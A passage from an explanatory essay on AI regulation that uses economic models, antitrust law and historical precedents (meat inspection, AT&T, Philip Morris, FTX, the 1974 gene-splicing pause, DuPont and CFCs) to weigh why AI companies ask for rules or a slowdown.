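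A limit on speed is especially unattractive to companies. A company can often pass the cost of tests and paperwork on to its customers, provided its competitors have the same costs, but a delay postpones sales. Asking for a delay also means admitting that the product may be dangerous, which can frighten customers and help people who sue. Oil producers and farmers have sometimes welcomed quotas because scarcity raised their prices. Slowing AI development limits how fast a product improves rather than how much a company sells, so its effect on profits is less obvious. It might still give a company longer to earn back the cost of one AI model before a better one replaces it.

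### When companies want rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and use it mainly for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, fix its prices, hold back substitutes and, above all, keep out new competitors. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

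Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that self-interested firms often have honest allies. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. Proving that a campaigner is sincere therefore doesn't settle who will gain from a law. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, calling chief executives who wanted government licences the bootleggers. A single AI company can contain both groups, with researchers who fear the technology and shareholders who would welcome fewer competitors.

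Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that burdens it. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $5 to the costs of its smaller competitors. The competitors raise their prices or sell less, and the market price rises by $3. The large company then earns $2 more per unit, despite its higher costs. Mark Zuckerberg described this advantage in 2018, in remarks quoted by Reason. He said Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while compliance "might be harder for a smaller company getting started".

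A fixed compliance cost produces this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose testing and audits cost every company $20 million a year, whatever its size. To spare small developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. The table shows the $20 million as a share of revenue, with and without such a threshold.

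| Annual revenue | Every company must comply | Only companies with $500 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold exempts the smallest company, which would otherwise pay 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest and probably close. The burden is then heaviest on medium-sized companies. A company with a 10% profit margin makes about $50 million just below the threshold and $30 million just above it. To make $50 million again, it would need $700 million in revenue. A company of that size may be a more serious competitor to an industry leader than any startup, so a threshold weakens the suspicion of self-interest without removing it. According to Lawfare, startups also dispute that the revenue thresholds spare them the work of compliance.

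### A race that no company wants to leave alone

A company might want audits or licences because they raise rivals' costs, but it is less obvious why it would want its own work to go slower. AI companies cite competition as the reason. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

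Two companies, A and B, can each pace their work or race. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paced.

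Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pacing. Racing against another racer is worth 0, which is less than the 1 from pacing. Both companies therefore pace, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. So a company can sincerely want a binding law and keep racing until it comes. A company that only pretended to want the law would also keep racing, so we can't tell whether a company is sincere from its speed alone.

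The penalty works only if companies expect to face it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*. Racing stops being worthwhile only when that is more than 1, so *p* must be above one half. Amodei's embedded evaluators would raise *p*, but they are no use without a penalty. The technology scholar Dave Karpf made this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his reply to the September essay. He wrote that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

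These numbers may be wrong in ways that change the result. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was an offer to competitors, not a request for legislators to set a speed limit. A company that sincerely makes this offer must value racing alone at less than 3. If both companies value it at 2.5 instead of 4, each does best by pacing when the other does, and mainly needs proof that the other has slowed. Inspection could provide that proof, and penalties would matter much less.

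The table also treats the companies as equals. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If the leader expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing, a law that gives it 3 makes it worse off. But if slowing all the companies preserves their current order, the leader may gain the most. A Chinese company outside the law could also keep racing, and if it were close behind, the American companies' payoff from pacing would fall from 3 towards 1.

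Two companies that expect to compete for years can sometimes cooperate without a law. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other cheats. Cheating gains a company 1 point immediately and loses it 1 point in every later round, so cooperation can last if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Cooperation is fragile if one head start could decide the whole competition, as recursive self-improvement might allow. It also requires some understanding between competitors, which American law may forbid.

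### Why competitors can't simply agree

The same table could describe a price-fixing cartel. Two companies would both earn more if they kept prices high, but each has a reason to undercut the other. An agreement would solve their problem at their customers' expense. An agreement to go slower is good for the public if it makes AI safer, but it hurts customers if it only delays better products. The table doesn't show which would happen, because it leaves out everyone except the companies.

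Antitrust law generally presumes that customers lose when competitors agree to limit output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, and courts do not consider the companies' reasons for them. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, says a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

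The rule of reason might not protect the companies either. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought the product. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

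Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, and the most risk if the companies sign a formal contract to stop. They could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The measures that would keep companies to a pause, such as commitments, inspection and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

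Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. As evidence they cite the July petition and the favourable responses of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis to Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared.

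The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their case is about whether the companies made an agreement with each other. Public statements on the same day are rather weak evidence of that, since American courts require more than parallel behaviour, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that at least some of the talks had yet to happen. Altman's reply may be more useful to the plaintiffs. He wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", though he could have meant work that each company would do separately.

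The request for a waiver found little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By then the companies may have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

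A company can consistently want both a law and an exemption, because either could end the race and an exemption might come sooner. Under a law, legislators and officials would decide how much companies must slow down, while a broad exemption would leave much of that decision to the companies. A company that received the exemption first would also have less reason to keep asking for the law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert worried about the long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already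 shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

The Justice Department and the FTC had already asked in February 2026 for comments on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wanted clear protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wanted protection for shared testing and for warnings about misuse, but thought exchanging plans for future output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". Companies could hardly agree on how fast to develop AI without exchanging such plans.

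Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, would leave the matter to a standards body, which could be entirely private or include government members. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), on the blog The Monopoly Problem, he argues that competitors left to choose a level of innovation would choose the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be much too low. Courts usually accept reasonable product standards, and members can agree not to use a product that fails them. But companies can also use safety standards to exclude competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit once organised a vote inside a fire-safety association to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. A standards body is also better suited to deciding whether a model is safe than to setting a speed for the whole industry.

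A law would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Asking for a law is also the safest thing competitors can do together to slow AI development. Under a doctrine that American courts developed in the 1960s, joint requests to government are generally lawful, even when the companies hope to reduce competition.

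### Competing explanations of the AI requests

Competition and antitrust law explain why a company that wants to slow down would turn to the government. Critics and supporters disagree about whether AI companies want to slow down, and why. The main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | The requests become stricter as evidence of danger grows, even where the rules would hurt the company |
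| The race | The company accepts limits only if its competitors face them too, and keeps its pace until then |
| Capture | The company favours high fixed costs and resists exemptions for small firms |
| Financial strain | The companies shortest of money ask most urgently, and lose interest when money is plentiful |
| Publicity | The requests stay vague and come near product launches or share sales |
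| Protection from liability or state laws | The company asks for federal preemption, and for compliance to count as a defence in court |

Amodei's explanation is that he is sincerely alarmed. He writes in his November essay that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016, so his concern long predates Anthropic, the business it might now protect. His requests have also become stricter as the models have become more dangerous, from disclosure in 2025 to a speed limit in 2026. Sincere alarm explains OpenAI's requests less well, since its published agenda is weaker than the licence Altman suggested in 2023. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is real, but says it cannot be aligned with his self-interest. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering.

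Most insiders who want a slowdown seem to be alarmed about AI and to believe they are in a race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him among executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone, and so want someone else to impose a slowdown.

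David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the best-known argument that these requests are attempts at capture. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that large companies can absorb "especially when their product is a single model family". He wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. If the $20 million in the earlier example applied to each model, a company with one model would pay $20 million, while a company with 30 would pay $600 million.

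Other critics make a similar accusation but want different remedies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies have no need to capture rules they created. Quartz made a milder version of the accusation in 2023, that a new competitor would find it harder to build a model under regulation than OpenAI had without any. At the time, startups were already much less supportive of regulation than Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

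Sacks is right about a rule that covers every model. But Amodei's plan is for frontier models, and his June proposal would have required tests only above a set amount of computing power, so most small custom models would be exempt. Whether the tests would apply to a business that adapts a frontier model depends largely on whether it has legally made a new one. VandeHei and Allen also report that safety advocates consider small models dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. That is a reason to doubt Sacks's conclusion, but it also strengthens his complaint about costs, because a law that covered small models would burden the companies he wants to protect.

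Regulatory capture explains audits and licences better than it explains the waiting period. That rule makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to build the next one, so it burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors but not startups without a frontier model. A leading company might still want the wait if it kept the others from overtaking it. President Trump asked why executives wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's objection that regulation would protect them from competition.

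Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that money could be the real reason for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money very quickly. Each has to keep spending because the other does, and a joint slowdown would let both spend less. The payoff table is the same as before, except that the benefit is savings instead of safety, and such an arrangement would be a cartel in the ordinary sense. Wimbish and Dayen describe the companies' plans for a self-regulatory standards body as "cartelization".

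The financial explanation would be more convincing if the company in the worst financial position had asked first. According to Karpf, Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters and was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market, but those quarters do not prove that it can afford the models it plans to build next. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". A company desperate for cash would be reluctant to pass up that money, unless it doubted that investors would pay enough for the shares.

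The blogger Rod Trent gives the crudest version of the publicity explanation. He wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "It is called 'existential risk.'" A warning that a product might take over the world does imply that it is impressive. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) also noted that Amodei's September essay came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction. The essay might have been an attempt to regain control of the story, but a chief executive who agreed with the researcher could also have published it that week.

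Companies may also want a reputation for being responsible. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in 2023 that his company stood to gain if trust set AI products apart. Alexandre Lebrun, who had worked at Meta before running a startup, told Quartz that large companies with a history of regulatory trouble were "being like a good student, showing some goodwill". Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies, and that this could happen even if the executives are sincere.

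Publicity as a motive fits OpenAI's November statement, which set no limit, better than Amodei's, which proposed a wait of a definite length and powers that the government could use against Anthropic. This kind of publicity can also hurt the companies, since the subscribers used the executives' public statements as evidence against their companies.

The last explanation is that companies want protection from lawsuits or state laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that a federal law on medical devices barred most state damages claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. An AI company might hope that a federal licence would have the same effect, if Congress wrote the law that way. Many businesses also want one set of rules nationwide. When the White House published a national framework for AI in March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified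 National Framework Governing AI* (2026) welcomed it as a way to prevent a "50-state patchwork". OpenAI, which treats state laws as a step towards a national standard, fits this explanation fairly well.

Anthropic fits this pattern badly. The policy framework it published with Amodei's June essay would let Congress override state laws only on the safety functions that a federal law covers, so states could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Amodei's November plan also rules out a liability shield for companies that follow the new rules.

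## Which earlier industries asked for rules, and what followed?

Companies have asked for rules on their own industries, or accepted them on favourable terms, for more than a century. Large meatpackers did so in 1906, the telephone company AT&T from 1907, the cigarette maker Philip Morris from 2000, and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. All of them wanted rules that let them keep selling their product. Requests to slow or end the activity itself are harder to find, but molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and the chemical company DuPont supported limits on one of its main products from 1986.

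### Meat inspection in 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filth and disease in Chicago's slaughterhouses. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators, who confirmed Sinclair's findings even though the packers had tried to clean up first, according to The New Atlantis. Roosevelt then threatened to publish their report. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act* credits this threat with getting Congress to act on an issue the industry wanted to avoid. Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana had introduced an inspection bill, and Congress attached a revised version to an agricultural spending bill, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Roosevelt signed it on 30 June. The law required federal inspectors to examine animals before slaughter and meat after processing, and it required companies shipping meat across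 state lines to meet sanitary standards and label the meat honestly.

In this version of the story, an angry public forced regulation on the packers. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large packers welcomed the 1906 law, partly because it would extend inspection to their smaller competitors. Since the early 1880s, when several European governments banned American pork, citing disease, the largest packers had wanted a federal stamp of approval to help them export. An inspection law of 1891 gave them one, but many small packers escaped it. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard took up Kolko's reading in *The Meat-Packing Myth* and called the older account an "orthodox myth".

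The packers did fight over the terms. Beveridge's original bill would have charged them a fee for every animal inspected and required a date on each can. Their allies in the House replaced the fee with $3 million a year from the Treasury and dropped the date requirement. The packers also wanted a broad right to challenge inspectors' decisions in court, but Roosevelt resisted and they did not get it. Judicial review was controversial at the time, including in the debate over regulating railways (Legal History Blog, 2018).

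The economist Patrick Newman offers a third account, in which the packers did not start the campaign for the 1906 law but lobbied defensively against a hostile bill until it helped them. They were one interest among many, along with competing packers, cattlemen, railways, local butchers, journalists and officials. Newman argues that inspection at public expense worked as a subsidy and led to a more concentrated industry and higher prices. He is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation, so he can be expected to stress the law's harms. But the sequence he describes fits the events of 1906 better than Kolko's does, since Roosevelt would hardly have needed a threat to pass a law the packers already wanted.

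### AT&T offers to be regulated

AT&T had a much clearer reason to ask for rules. The original telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had wired half the nation, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. Prices fell wherever these companies competed with AT&T. AT&T's annual report for 1909 listed its average revenue per subscriber in such cities as $31.32, down from $71.17 in 1894.

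Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and began to argue for a publicly regulated monopoly in the company's report for that year. According to the 1910 report, quoted in Mises Wire, Vail wanted a single telephone system that would reach everyone and did not believe that separate companies could build one. The report argued that a single company under suitable "control and regulation" would give better service at lower cost than either competing companies or a government-owned monopoly. A contemporary newspaper article, *For Public Control*, reported Vail's view that public regulation had come to stay and ought to stay. It added that nobody in financial circles had expected such frankness.

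The inconvenience Vail described was real, because competing telephone systems often did not connect and a shop might need two telephones to hear from all its customers. But Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* points out that AT&T itself was refusing to connect the competitors it had not yet bought. A government worried about duplicate telephones could have ordered the companies to connect their lines and let them keep competing.

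In 1910 Congress put interstate telephone rates under the Interstate Commerce Commission, and many states set up commissions of their own. But the government had not yet accepted AT&T's monopoly. By 1913 the company faced federal antitrust action, and the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, was pressing for public ownership. On 19 December, Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, sent the government a letter of concessions. AT&T would sell its stock in the telegraph company Western Union, which was worth $30 million according to the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*. It would also let competitors use its long-distance lines and stop buying competing companies.

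The last promise did not hold for long. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* describes how the attorney general reinterpreted it in 1914 so that competing local exchanges could merge, even when one of them belonged to AT&T. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. The Post Office ran the whole system for a year from August 1918. In 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. AT&T ended up with 98% of long-distance service and kept its monopoly until the government broke up the company in 1984.

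Vail may well have believed that one regulated company would serve the public best, and the telephone network did eventually reach nearly every home. Regulators also limited what AT&T could charge, which was a real concession by the company. But competition was already taking away the profits it gave up, and it received protection from competitors in return.

### Philip Morris changes sides

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules to limit the marketing of cigarettes to young people. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all American cigarettes, joined other companies in court to argue that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2000. A month before the ruling, Philip Morris had said publicly that it was open to some regulation. A lobbyist for a competitor called Philip Morris's positions "nuts", according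 to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), a law journal comment written shortly before Congress gave the FDA that power.

Barker quotes internal company records that show what kind of regulation Philip Morris wanted. One condition was that federal law override certain damages claims under state law. When a draft bill in 2000 left this out, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill it. The company also criticised two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress.

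Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 12 June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes it as a compromise between health organisations and Philip Morris. The act gave the FDA power over ingredients, marketing and new products, and required large graphic warnings on cigarette packets. It also restored states' right to restrict cigarette advertising, which a 1965 law had taken away. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all nicotine. The act banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but not menthol, which is in about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoke. Most new products needed the FDA's approval, but those already on sale in February 2007 were exempt.

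Critics thought this arrangement would protect Philip Morris's lead. Bob Levy of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told Investor's Business Daily that it would lock in the company's market share, because competitors would find it harder to overtake Marlboro through advertising. Reynolds, Philip Morris's largest competitor, lobbied against the bill. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded that it could strengthen Philip Morris but thought FDA oversight was worth it. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes* names a more immediate threat to the company, cheap new brands such as Bronco and Roger. Uniform manufacturing standards would presumably have raised these rivals' costs.

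Glantz and colleagues agree that even a perfect law would have helped the market leader, but they think the company also wanted a better reputation and some protection in court. They cite a 1998 company legal paper proposing that the government take on the job of telling smokers about the risks. The company itself explained that it needed uniform standards and an official outside body to review its work. According to Barker, Paul Billings, the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist, was cynical at first but came to believe that the company's change was genuine.

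The market-share argument is plausible, but it was a prediction. Levy made it before the law passed, and Glantz and colleagues published their critique less than seven weeks after it passed. A company that keeps its lead under a new law might have kept it without the law. The evidence from Scruggs is stronger because it shows which missing clause would have made the company oppose a bill.

The dangers of smoking were well established by then. In 2006 a federal judge had found that Philip Morris and other cigarette companies broke racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld the ruling three weeks before Congress passed the act. The act did not end the industry's resistance. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts that cigarette companies challenged the first set of graphic warnings as a violation of free speech, and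 a court struck down the warnings in 2012. The FDA issued a new set in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying it at the end of 2022.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's bill

Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and ran it from the Bahamas. In 2022 he was the best-known supporter of the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a bill by the two leading members of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman. Stabenow explained in the record of a committee hearing that no federal agency then supervised direct trading in Bitcoin or Ether, the two most traded cryptocurrencies. The bill would have given that job to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets for goods such as grain and oil.

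Bankman-Fried lobbied on an unusual scale. CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022) reports that he gave $5.2 million to support Joe Biden's presidential campaign and another $40 million, mostly to help Democrats, before the 2022 midterm elections. He also met the CFTC's chair, Rostin Behnam, ten times about an FTX application to the agency. He claimed to have spent "tens of thousands" of hours with the commission, which would be more than two years around the clock if he meant only his own time. The head of one trade group told Fortune (2022) that Bankman-Fried and FTX were the driving force behind the bill.

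The bill offered FTX respectability and a regulator it already knew well. Bankman-Fried's support for it caused friction with other crypto executives, who were less enthusiastic, according to The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse*.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have, because it had passed their deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Behnam told senators that the bill could in theory have kept FTX and Alameda in check (Blockworks, *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*). Senator Michael Bennet wondered why FTX had lobbied so hard for a bill "that it could never comply with" (CoinMarketCap, *Sam Bankman-Fried Lobbied For Regulatory Bill That Would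 Have Killed FTX*). Behnam said he had wondered the same thing and could not speak for Bankman-Fried.

There is some evidence that this kind of regulation works. LedgerX, the only FTX business registered with the CFTC according to Fortune (2022), stayed out of the bankruptcy. But the bill might not have stopped the fraud, because FTX's main exchange was abroad and officially did not accept American customers, so an American law might not have reached it. Bankman-Fried may have counted on that, or he may have expected to replace the money before any inspector arrived.

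Stabenow and Boozman promised to continue with the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Others still use the collapse to argue for legislation. In August 2026 the Crypto Council for Innovation's *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026) argued for a newer Senate bill, which would require exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The council is an industry group, so crypto companies were again asking for a law to prevent conduct like FTX's.

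### The biologists' pause

Unlike the other five cases, the pause in gene-splicing research came from scientists rather than companies. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a student in his laboratory, intended to insert the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

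Two years later other researchers showed how to move genes between species routinely, and the worry spread. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One would create bacteria with new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, as *Trust in Science* explains. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

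About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow a pause in recombinant DNA experiments. Nearly all came from universities and public institutes, and a few came from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, reconstructed the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued for negligence and that government would insist on a say. This made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day they voted to replace the pause with safety rules. Only four or five voted against, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

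The NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who ignored them.

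By then the public had joined the argument. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about work at its universities, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson's staff had drafted the first and mildest of these bills, mainly to override local rules with temporary federal ones. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had urged Congress to set uniform national rules. Technology companies later made a similar request when they asked for federal preemption.

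The scientists did not want Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created an 11-member national commission, including six non-biologists, to license and inspect laboratories. Scientists who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A letter against the bill drew signatures from 137 scientists. Lederberg warned of a danger to scientific freedom in a letter to the Senate in June 1977 (Lederberg, 1977). Watson, who had helped write the 1974 letter, came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In New York, biologists lobbied the governor until he vetoed a restrictive state bill, and Kennedy postponed action on his own bill that September, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).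 Congress never passed any of the bills.

A critic could say that the biologists liked rules only while they were writing them. Asilomar supports this to some extent, since they had united there to keep control of the outcome. But Sullivan wrote at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that new findings had convinced several of those who first raised the alarm that the research was safe, and that they were trying to block only the strictest provisions. People who ask for caution because they do not know the risk can reasonably ask for less caution when they learn more.

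The biologists also had more to gain than their reputation for selflessness suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and its co-inventor Herbert Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg knew about the patent plans before Asilomar, though Stanford's biochemists had reservations about them. The university argued that owning the patent would help it enforce safety. Yi finds little evidence of this, and points out that researchers in California broke the new rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. This doesn't make the pause a commercial scheme, because it delayed the same experiments that a company would have wanted to commercialize.

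The danger turned out to be minimal. No one accidentally created an epidemic germ in the next three decades, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the start of 1979. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He still considers the caution prudent, because nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the risk.

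Fredrickson also writes in the memoir that the rules limited the experiments that could have measured the danger. Amodei's case for slowing AI, by contrast, assumes that testing can continue, since a company can keep testing an existing model while it waits to build the next one. The wait would help less if the most important faults appeared only in the next model.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

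Of the six, DuPont is the closest example of a company asking for limits on its own business, and historians disagree about why it did so. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and nearly a quarter of the world's. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

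DuPont at first resisted regulation of CFCs. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked legislators to wait two or three years and warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Customers and regulators did not wait, and CFCs soon disappeared from most American aerosol cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result. European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, then abandoned the work when the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules.

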